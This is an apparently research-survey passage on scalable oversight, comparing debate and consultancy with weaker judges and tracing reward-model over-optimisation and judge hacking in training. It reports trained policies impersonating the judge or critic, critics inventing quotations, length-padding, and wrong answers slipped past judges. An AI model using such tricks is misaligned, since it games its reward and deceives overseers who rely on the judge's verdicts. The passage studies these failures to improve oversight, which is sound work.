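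Kenton and colleagues suggest that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate and that Gemini Pro 1.5 did not need one, since it was judging copies of itself. If so, debate helps judges that are weaker than the debaters but not too weak. The evidence for a benefit in this middle range is weak, because GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 had roughly similar ability but their p-values fell on either side of 0.05.

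The judges differed in model family as well as strength, since GPT-3.5 comes from OpenAI and the others from Google. In the tournament, the Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its general ability would predict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a judge rates text from its own family more highly. If so, Gemini Pro 1.0 and GPT-3.5 may have judged the same debate differently for reasons unrelated to skill.

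At least one later paper cites findings of this kind as a result about the capability gap. *The Oversight Game* (2025), a theoretical paper on when people should intervene in an AI agent's work, describes a 2024 study of weak models judging strong ones (apparently this one) as showing that oversight works under some conditions but "breaks down when capability gaps become too large".

The failure in the experiment occurred with the weakest judge, Gemma 7B, while the debaters were held fixed. When Kenton and colleagues instead widened the capability gap by giving the same judge stronger debaters, accuracy stayed level or rose slightly. A reader of the summary would expect stronger debaters to cause a breakdown, but the experiment did not show one.

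Khan and colleagues also gave the same debates to several judges. More capable judges were more accurate after a debate but gained little from consultancy. The best format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models try to settle their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised accuracy by 6.3% for the weakest judge and lowered it by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger ones. Elasky and colleagues later looked beyond the judge's general ability and found that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

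### What beating consultancy means

Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose the judge agrees with the consultant in a share a of the sessions where the consultant is right, and in a share b of those where it is wrong. Then

accuracy = (a + 1 − b) / 2

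A judge who always agrees scores 50%. A judge who agrees 90% of the time can score at most 60%, by agreeing with every correct answer and 80% of the wrong ones.

According to Arnesen and colleagues, the judge in Khan's study agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time, so its accuracy had to be below 60%. As consultants approach winning every session, accuracy must fall towards 50%. The downward trend in accuracy is therefore partly a result of the protocol and of a judge that agreed too readily. Debate has no such limit, because whenever one debater wins, the other loses.

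Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their judge partly to remove this habit of agreement. With the new judge, accuracy neither rose nor fell clearly as consultants became more skilled. They also tested two stronger versions of consultancy, in which consultants argue for both answers but never see each other's arguments:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, who may have either answer | 68% |
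| One consultant for each answer, in separate sessions whose results are averaged | 72% |
| Both consultants' arguments side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Debate was nine points more accurate than ordinary consultancy, and seven of those points came from judges hearing both sides. Only two can come from the features special to debate, in which opponents train against each other and answer each other's arguments. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither side could reply, as after two-turn debates. The original argument for debate depends on refutation, but there was little sign in this experiment that refutation mattered.

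An earlier progress report from NYU's Alignment Research Group had found that the judge's accuracy also rose with skill in baselines without debate's distinctive features. In the finished paper, accuracy clearly rose with skill only in debate. That rise was 4 points, less than the judge gained from reading both consultants' arguments together.

Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it chooses. As the consultant, Gemini Pro 1.5 chose correctly on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of image questions, so a judge could do well by agreeing with it. In open debate, one debater chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. Judges agreed less often with correct choices than in open consultancy, but rejected many more of the wrong ones.

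Overall accuracy can hide this advantage. Suppose, as an invented example, that the model is right on 84% of questions. With a consultant, the judge accepts 95% of the model's right answers and rejects 10% of its wrong ones, for an accuracy of 81.4%. With a debate, the judge accepts 85% and rejects 45%, for an accuracy of 78.6%. The debate judge is less accurate overall but catches more than four times as many errors. If a developer trains a model on the verdicts, the model will learn to repeat the errors that the judge accepted.

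Later papers differ in how carefully they describe the comparison with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) includes the essential condition that researchers assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which models oversight with Elo ratings, cites the studies by Khan and Kenton for the finding that "interacting with a stronger agent can improve the judge's accuracy". This is true of debates on hidden texts, but a consultant is also a stronger agent, and Khan and colleagues found that judges did worse as consultants became more persuasive.

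### From stronger debaters to superhuman ones

Khan and colleagues wrote that their results suggest that "with even stronger debaters, non-experts using debate can obtain higher accuracy". They called the evidence weak, and the gap between their debaters and superhuman ones is larger than "even stronger" implies.

The models had been trained to be honest, which may handicap the debater that has to defend a false answer. Some of the truth's advantage in the ratings may come from that handicap, which a deceptive model would not have. Michael and colleagues add that even their human debaters may have missed the best dishonest strategies, which might include arguments too tangled to refute in the time available. Stronger debaters are more likely to find these strategies, so a trend that rises among today's models could later fall.

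Most of the evidence on debate comes from experiments in which the judge could not read a text that the debaters could. When the judge was instead less skilled than the debaters, Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped little or not at all. Superhuman debaters would have both more skill and more information than human judges.

Finally, Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues did not train their debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei intended debate as a training method, and training reinforces whatever wins, including arguments that exploit the judge's weaknesses. Picking the most persuasive of 16 arguments only partly reproduces this effect. Arnesen and colleagues did train their debaters, but these were small models, less capable than the judge.

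In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the model was rewarded for convincing the judge directly. It soon learned to trick the judge, for example by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge itself, and the share of correct solutions fell while the reward kept rising. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

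| Training signal | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The gain at the peak is about 2 points, but the debate-trained model also kept its accuracy as training went on, so the choice of stopping point matters less. The paper reports a PGR of 45%, using the model trained against the judge alone as the baseline. If the baseline were the judge's own score on the problems (66.7%), as in OpenAI's definition, PGR would be about 76% with debate and 56% without it.

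The result supports debate as a training method, though it also confirms the worry about stronger debaters. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this. The researchers think debate training will lead models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters. Weakening the judge by turning off its reasoning and shortening its answers made it less reliable, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss.

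In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment found a similar danger without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to a problem and kept those that a weaker judge preferred. On a set of programming problems, stronger selection made the solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic removed the effect, but choosing the most effective critiques brought no measurable further gain. The test covered only 28 questions, so it could have missed a small benefit. Like the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues, this one suggests that an opposing argument can help even when the two sides do not get better at answering each other.

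Kenton, Janzer and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters have similar architectures and training data, whereas people and a superhuman AI would differ in both, and oversight could fail in other ways. Their set-up is closer to bootstrapping, in which each generation of models judges the next.

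## Changing only the judge: a 2026 debate experiment

Debate clearly helps judges who cannot see a text that the debaters can see. Kenton and colleagues found mixed results for judges who see everything and lack only skill. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) retested that harder case with newer models in *When does debate help a weak judge?* In one experiment, they gave a set of finished debates to a stronger judge, so only the judge changed.

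### A proposer, a critic and a judge

A model called the proposer solves a problem and submits its answer. A second copy of the same model, the critic, reviews the answer and states whether it agrees. Both then make further speeches, and a weaker model, the judge, decides whether the proposer's answer is right.

The researchers used programming problems from CodeContests+ and puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The programming problems come from competitions, and a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of the answer must be right. Each pair of models worked on about 980 programming problems or 120 puzzles.

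The comparison protocol is open consultancy, so the proposer defends its own answer, which was right on most problems, and there is no critic.

The critic is also free to agree, unlike the debaters in earlier experiments. By the researchers' counts, it agreed in between two thirds and four fifths of sessions, depending on the pair, so both models were usually on the same side. Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study with human debaters, commented that the protocol sounded like "a scaffolded grader" rather than adversarial debate. Elasky and colleagues accepted that it is not adversarial.

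They scored the judge by macro-F1, because a judge who accepts everything can look good on accuracy when most answers are right. For right answers, and then for wrong ones, the researchers calculate

F1 = 2 × answers of that kind the judge labelled correctly / (answers of that kind + answers the judge gave that label)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right answers and wrong answers. Suppose a proposer is right on 608 of 1,000 problems and the judge accepts every answer. Accuracy is 60.8%, but F1 is 1,216/1,608, or 0.756, for right answers and zero for wrong ones, so macro-F1 is 0.378.

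### Five pairs of debater and judge

The table gives each model's success rate when it solves the problems alone. The last column is macro-F1 after a debate minus macro-F1 after a consultancy, in hundredths, which the researchers call points. The number in the name of a Qwen or gpt-oss model is its parameter count in billions.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
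|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant. The other two are indistinguishable from zero, though the experiment could have missed a gain of less than about 3 to 5 points.

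Parameter counts predict capability poorly here. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B has more than three times as many parameters as Qwen3.5-35B, but they solve nearly the same share of the programming problems (67.7% and 65.2%). Qwen3.5-122B is almost the same size as gpt-oss-120B but solves 6 percentage points more. The two Opus models are successive versions of one product, but the newer one solves twice as many puzzles.

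Size ratios do not predict the gain either. The Qwen debater that helped its judge was about 3.5 times the judge's size, while the two debaters that did not help were 6 and 9 times the size of their judges. The capability gap also fails to predict the gain. Qwen3.5-122B and gpt-oss-120B are both 9 points above their judges, yet one pair gained 14 points and the other almost nothing. The model family, the capability level and sometimes the task all change from row to row, so the table can only suggest explanations, not test them.

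The size of the gain also depends on the measure. Michael pointed out that a judge gets a higher F1 if it accepts and rejects in balanced proportions, even when it is guessing. If half the answers are right, a guessing judge that accepts half of them gets a macro-F1 of 0.5, while one that accepts nine in ten gets about 0.4. Elasky and colleagues then calculated that this effect could explain about 1 of the 14 points for the larger Qwen pair. They also reported plain accuracy, which rose by 7.6 to 10.9 points on the three successful pairs, less than the headline F1 gains.

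Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers. With Gemini, the judge accepted a wrong grid on 18.3% of puzzles after a consultancy and 8.3% after a debate.

### A better critic and a judge who checks

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairs with two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check what the critic says instead of summarising it.

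The gains cannot be explained only by models finding it easier to check an answer than to produce one, which was the first explanation the researchers considered. The debaters in all five pairs found checking easier, but two of the pairs gained nothing. For a pair to gain, the critic also has to beat the judge. The next table compares critics and judges by macro-F1, calculated for the critics from the researchers' counts of their errors. The judge here sees the proposer's answer but no speeches.

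| Debater → judge | Critic | Judge without speeches | Critic's lead | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → 35B | 0.86 | 0.66 | +19 | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.72 | +18 | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 → 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 | +12 | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 0.74 | 0.73 | +1 | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B → 20B | 0.73 | 0.79 | −6 | +1.4 |

Debate helped when, and only when, the critic was clearly better than the judge at evaluating answers. The gpt-oss critic was worse at this than the judge, although it came from a model six times as large that solved more of the problems. The relevant gap is therefore in evaluating answers, and a model can be worse at this even if it is better at solving problems.

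The evidence for the second condition is weaker. Claude Opus read samples of transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict, and marked whether the judge had done any of its own checking. In the three successful pairs, the judge had done so in 91% to 100% of these debates. With gpt-oss, the rate was 82% after a consultancy and 31% after a debate. With the smaller Qwen pair, it was 67% after a consultancy and 53% after a debate. No person reviewed Claude's labels.

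The researchers' later analysis is hard to reconcile with those high rates. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labels correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues wrote that the judge is "likely just rubber stamping" the critic's view. They added that the critic probably errs on harder problems, which would lower the judge's recall even without rubber stamping. A judge can also write out its own check and still reach the critic's conclusion.

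The worked examples from Elasky and colleagues do not settle the matter, because their descriptions don't match the published transcripts. In one example, the problem is to build a tree (a branching diagram) with n nodes whose branch sizes add up to s. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the program rejected only totals below n. Elasky and colleagues write that the critic pointed out the right minimum and gave a failing case. In the transcript, the critic declares the program correct. Its reasoning spilled into its speech, where it works out the minimum of 2n − 1 and then decides to keep defending the program. The judge came up with the failing case, three nodes and a total of 3, and ruled against both models. It may have taken the minimum from the spilled reasoning, if it could see that text.

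Their example of failure has a similar problem. The task is to count the grid points that must be blocked to seal off a disc of radius n. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic correctly objected that the program mishandles n = 0, and the judge dismissed the objection by inventing a special case in the code. But the published program does contain that special case. The critic had described a different program, one that prints 4 × n, and the judge noticed this. Neither of them found the real error, which is that the program prints 16 for a radius of 4 when the answer is 20. So the judge did check the critic's claim, but the check did not help because the claim was false.

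The effects of the two conditions also cannot be separated in these data, because both hold for three pairs and neither holds for the other two. Testing a pair with a strong critic and a passive judge would show whether checking matters. The researchers describe the critic's lead as a good explanation of their results, "not a law established at scale", because they have only five pairs.

### The same debates before a stronger judge

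The study's best-controlled test uses the larger Qwen pair. The researchers kept every answer and speech from the 976 programming problems and replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the same model as the debaters.

| What the judge reads | 35B judge | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| Consultancy | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| Answer and the critic's opening statement | 0.846 | 0.847 |
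| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |
| Gain from debate over consultancy | 0.140 | 0.033 |

With the stronger judge, debate's gain over the baseline fell by three quarters to 0.033, which is still statistically significant (p = 0.008). Scores after a debate hardly changed, but the baseline rose because the stronger judge could spot many wrong answers without a critic.

Both judges ended up close to the critic's own score of 0.86, which fits the suspicion that they were mostly adopting the critic's view. Once a good critic was present, improving the judge did not raise the score.

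The new judge's solo success rate is 74%, up from 65% for the old one, which closes the 9-point capability gap. Debate may help less after the swap because the gap is smaller, or because the new judge is good enough not to need help with problems of this difficulty.

Two further runs would help to separate these explanations. In the first, the 35B judge would assess debates between copies of Qwen3.5-35B, and the researchers already have these debates from the smaller Qwen pair. The capability gap would be zero, as in the 122B run, but the judge would be weaker. A gain of about 3 points would suggest that the gap matters most, and a much larger gain would suggest that the judge's own capability does. In the second run, the 122B judge would be paired with a debater about 9 points stronger than itself. If the gain returned to 14 points, a better judge would still need debate whenever the debaters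 were far enough ahead.

The researchers tried a similar swap on the smaller Qwen pair, replacing Qwen3-4B with Qwen3.5-4B as judge. The new judge kept producing repetitive text, so they did not report its scores.

No run, including those in the appendices, pairs debaters with a judge from a different developer. A commenter suggested that a critic and judge from one family may miss the same errors. Elasky and colleagues thought this likely and promised to test it, but their June 2026 revision still describes only same-family pairs.

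### Prompts, baselines and choice of tasks

The judge's instructions mattered about as much as some of the differences between models. The original prompt told the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through the code itself before deciding. The researchers removed four such passages and reran both Qwen judges. The table gives the gain from debate in points.

| Judge's prompt | 35B judge | 122B judge |
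|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.0 | 3.3 |
| Simpler | 7.3 | 1.9 (not significant) |

With the simpler prompt, the 35B judge's score after a consultancy rose from 0.692 to 0.774, while its score after a debate barely changed. Half of debate's original gain over consultancy therefore came from a prompt that made the judge reject too many correct programs when it had no critic. The researchers treat 7.3 as the more reliable estimate of the gain. Swapping the judge cut the gain by about three quarters under either prompt, so that result depends less on the prompt than the size of the gain does.

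By contrast, gpt-oss-20B did worse in every format with the simpler prompt, partly because the scoring program could not read the form of some verdicts. The researchers did not rerun the puzzles with the simpler prompt, so the gains for Gemini and Opus are based on 120 puzzles and one set of instructions. The statistical margin on the Opus gain runs from 6 to 26 points.

In June the researchers added mathematics problems for the Qwen and gpt-oss pairs. They count the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair as successes on these problems because debate beat consultancy. The last column shows the judge's score when it reads only the proposer's answer.

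| Debater → judge, mathematics | Debate | Consultancy | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → 35B | 0.690 | 0.535 | 0.641 |
| gpt-oss-120B → 20B | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.541 | 0.625 |

The gpt-oss judge did just as well with no speeches as after a debate, so its apparent gain from debate over consultancy comes from consultants who persuaded it to accept wrong answers. The smaller Qwen judge did worse after a debate than with the answer alone. On the programming problems and puzzles, however, the three successful pairs beat the answer-only baseline by 15 to 19 points.

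The choice of tasks may also favour debate. In an earlier experiment on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, the judge accepted 90% of wrong programs after a debate, compared with 30% when it saw only the answer. The researchers traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, and an automated review flagged problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. These flaws are a good reason to drop the benchmark, but debate did badly where the answer key was unreliable, and developers should expect unreliable keys on tasks that people struggle to check.

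The later speeches added nothing measurable. On the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the full debate or only the answer and the critic's opening statement. For Gemini, the shorter version cost about $0.13 a puzzle instead of $0.49. Arnesen and colleagues had also found that one-turn debates worked as well as longer ones.

### What the experiment says about stronger debaters

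The Gemini pair gave the most encouraging result for oversight. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only 13% of the puzzles, but its macro-F1 as a judge rose from 0.72 when it saw only the answer to 0.91 after a debate. So a judge can make good use of a critic on problems it rarely solves itself, at least when a proposed answer is easier to check than to find.

The experiment does not show that debate helps more as debaters get stronger, because no run kept the judge fixed and changed the debaters. Testing this would take one judge, such as Qwen3.5-35B, and a series of debaters from the same family. Elasky and colleagues report that debate helps once the judge is above a capability threshold, but they infer this from pairs that also differ in family, task and critic. The researchers also did not train any model on the judge's verdicts, so the results do not cover debaters that have learned to exploit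 the judge.

Before using the method, Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic classifies better than the judge on a small sample with known answers. Developers can do this for programming problems. For work that no person can grade, they would have to assume that the critic's lead on easier tasks carries over.

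## Training against a supervisor's scores: policy size and reward-model size

A supervisor that grades finished answers well, as some judges did in the study by Elasky and colleagues, may do worse once developers train a model on its verdicts, because the training changes the model's answers.

Suppose a supervisor grades 97 of 100 sample answers correctly, and one of its three mistakes is to accept a wrong answer because it ends with a confident summary. If developers reward a model for every accepted answer, the model will learn to write confident summaries, because they earn the reward whether or not the answer is right. A flaw that affected 1 answer in 100 before training may affect most answers afterwards, although the supervisor has not changed.

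The student here is the policy, which is the model being trained, and the supervisor is the reward model that scores its answers. The true reward is the score an answer deserves by the standard the developers care about. Over-optimisation happens when more training raises the reward model's score but lowers the true reward. Many recent papers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits its supervisor's mistakes. OpenAI's 2023 grid could not show either effect because its reward-modelling task had no reinforcement learning step.

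### A "gold" reward model in place of people

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) varied policy size and reward-model size separately. Measuring the true reward with human raters would have been expensive, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. The policies had 1.2 or 6 billion parameters. All the models had the GPT-3 architecture.

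The researchers then optimised a policy against one of the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold model. They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the reward model's highest-scoring answer is kept, so the policy does not change. Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, which describes how far the new distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n sampling it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

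best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

The original policy scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The coefficient α sets how much early optimisation gains, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. Gao and colleagues suggest that noise in the reward model lowers α, while β mostly reflects the reward model's failures on answers unlike its training data. Each method has its own α and β. The second formula probably fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

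The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

The table applies the best-of-n formula with invented coefficients. Both reward models have α = 1, and the better one has a smaller β.

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1.18 |
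| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

The curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the score is α²/4β. The first reward model therefore reaches its peak score of 1 with about 150 answers, and the second reaches its peak of 1.25 with about 1,400. Reducing β by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter and allows nearly ten times as many answers before quality starts to fall. A developer looking only at the reward model's own scores would miss the peak, because those scores keep rising.

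To test the effect of reward-model size, Gao and colleagues kept the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed. As the reward model grew, β fell smoothly under both methods. In reinforcement learning, the same α fit every reward-model size, so the benefit of a larger reward model appeared only in β.

Policy size mattered much less than reward-model size. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same difference between the reward model's score and the gold score. In this experiment, a wider capability gap made over-optimisation worse when it came from a smaller supervisor but not from a larger student.

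That is encouraging for oversight, but it is based on only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that the laws may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which theirs could not do.

### Repeats with newer models

Later researchers have extended the laws to other training methods and newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on preferences, without a reward model. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the good fit is only weak evidence for the exact formula.

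Gao and colleagues had found no clean law for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one. With M comparisons and a limit K on the KL divergence, the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Whichever of the two is smaller limits the gain, so developers should let the policy move further only as the logarithm of their data grows. If the gain were proportional to this formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the peak by only about 40%. The law fitted reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, using a gold model with 70 billion. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted equally well. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers from one unchanged policy, so their experiments do not test the law in training.

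In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. The supervisor was a language model that compared two stories, and a 32-billion-parameter gold model measured quality. All the models came from the Qwen3 family. The Elo ratings below come from the gold model and are averaged over the five best checkpoints of each run. They are for runs in which the supervisor gave a verdict without reasoning first.

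| Policy | Judge | Gold rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 1467 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 1513 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | 1630 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 1645 |

Increasing either size helped, and a larger judge still helped when it was already bigger than the policy.

With a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring, larger policies peaked sooner. The 8-billion policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion policy at about step 320, while the two smaller ones peaked near the end of training, at about step 460. The apparent conflict with the 2022 finding on policy size may arise because Gao and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence, while Raychev and colleagues compared them at equal training steps. Each setting had only one training run. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a fixed supervisor works equally well for students of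 every size.

A stronger supervisor also helped in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a model checked medical and scientific answers against a list of criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the training reward rose sharply, but scores from a panel of stronger models rose much less. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B kept improving until the final checkpoint.

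### The judge's own ability or the gap

In these experiments, a better supervisor also changes the capability gap, so the benefit could come from either the supervisor's strength or the gap. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two by pairing policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with eight judges. The task was school mathematics, and the judge marked each solution right or wrong without access to the correct answer.

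The table covers four of the 12 pairs, all from the Qwen2.5 family. The AUC column shows how well the judge ranked right answers above wrong ones before training. The last two columns show the change on problems outside the training set over 150 training steps.

| Policy | Judge | Judge's AUC | Policy's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 0.74 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
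| 0.5 billion | 3 billion | 0.84 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5 billion | 7 billion | 0.89 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 0.87 | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |

The policies could fool a judge with simple errors. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was right except the last, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31 instead of 41.

To check that the training method could teach anything, Wang also rewarded the policies for correct answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy gained 5.4 points, but the 0.5-billion-parameter policy made no clear gain, so the judge may not be the reason the smaller policy failed to improve.

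Wang's results favour the judge's own ability, rather than its lead over the policy, as the explanation for how quickly it comes to accept wrong answers. By Wang's measure, the 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion policy than the 7-billion judge was of the 1.5-billion policy. Yet the 3-billion judge was halfway to accepting every wrong answer after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion judge. More accurate judges also ended up accepting fewer wrong answers. However, Wang notes that 12 pairs are too few to separate the effect of the judge's ability statistically from that of the gap. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did, so the study provides little evidence about supervisors that are clearly weaker than their students.

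The same runs show that training pressure can affect oversight even when the capability gap does not widen. The policies did not become noticeably better at mathematics and the judges never changed, but the judges accepted more and more wrong answers as training went on.

Wang also cites the 2022 finding on policy size and adds that Gao and colleagues noted a conflict with other internal findings. In the 2022 paper, they made that remark about a different result, on how many comparisons reward models of different sizes need before they start to improve.

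### Debate as a training signal

The debate-training study by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, published in August 2026, kept the policy's starting point fixed and changed the judge. The weakened judge was the standard judge, run without reasoning and with replies of fewer than 50 words, so both judges came from the same model family.

The judge reads only the solution in the one-turn format. The two-turn format adds the critic's review, and the three-turn format adds the solver's reply. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is the rest.

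The researchers measured the judge's quality with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

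Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. A judge that accepts 60 of the right answers and 10 of the 30 wrong ones has an accuracy of 80% and an MCC of 0.52. If training leads it to accept 68 right answers and 28 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 70%, but its MCC falls to 0.09. The researchers treated a falling MCC as the sign of reward hacking.

| Format | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
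| One turn | MCC falls steadily | Least stable |
| Two turns | MCC stays stable for much longer | In between |
| Three turns | No advantage over two turns in early runs | Most stable |

Training against the weakened judge with three turns gave nearly the same accuracy on new problems as training against the standard judge with two. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but fell at a similar rate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suggest that how fast a judge gets worse may matter more than its starting quality, although they also found that a low starting MCC slows training. They compared only two curves in one task, so the idea needs testing with more judges. If they are right, testing a judge before training measures its starting quality but not the more important rate of decline.

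The arguments did not become more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic often invented quotations from the solution, and the solver accused the critic in capital letters in its reply. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics with three turns. In the one-turn format with the standard judge, the solver impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

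Policies may also learn to exploit a judge more easily than they learn mathematics. When the reward came from the judge, scores on new problems stayed close to scores on the training problems. The gap was much larger when the reward came from correct answers. The researchers suggest that a judge makes similar errors across questions, whereas mathematical skill is more specific to each question. If so, a policy may need only a few problems where a trick works to learn to use it on many others.

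In a separate test, they trained the critic on correct labels. It learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to get better at convincing the judge. So a better critic, which Elasky and colleagues found helpful, may not be enough during training if the judge does not change its verdict.

### What fixed answers leave out

A supervisor that is more accurate on fixed answers can be worse to train against. In the study by Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges were more accurate on fixed pairs of stories than judges that answered directly, but they trained policies with a lower peak rating in seven of eight settings. It is uncertain which kind of judge is better to train against, because the two kinds also learned by different methods, and a different model preferred the stories from the direct judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons. Whichever kind is better, in one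 run a policy's rating from its own reasoning judge rose from 1808 to 1972 while its rating from the gold model fell from 803 to 502.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) describes a similar reversal in an experiment by Huang and colleagues. One small model failed many tests for known flaws, but the policy did not exploit it. After the researchers fine-tuned that model into a more accurate checker, the policy exploited the fine-tuned version.

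A policy can exploit a flaw in its judge only if it sometimes writes the kind of answer that triggers it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, only 19 of the starting policy's 174,760 answers matched any of 14 families of hacking patterns. But a rare trick can spread quickly. In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, the policy writes several answers to each question, and each answer's reward is adjusted by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. In a group of eight, an accepted answer gets an adjusted reward of 2.65 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but 0.38 if the judge accepts seven. An accepted wrong answer is therefore reinforced most strongly on hard problems, where the policy finds few right answers.

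Experiments that grade fixed answers cannot support claims about supervision during training, because they measure how often a supervisor errs on answers that nobody has optimised against it. This is true whether they vary the student, the supervisor, the capability gap or the model family.

Picking the best of several answers usually applies only a little pressure. The best of 16 arguments, which Khan and colleagues used in their debates, corresponds to d = 1.35, and the best of four to d = 0.80. In the worked example above, the gold score peaks at d = 2 even with the poorer reward model, so it would only improve under selection this mild. A claim about training therefore requires measuring the supervisor's quality repeatedly while the policy trains, at each model size compared.

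## Oversight success as a function of the Elo gap

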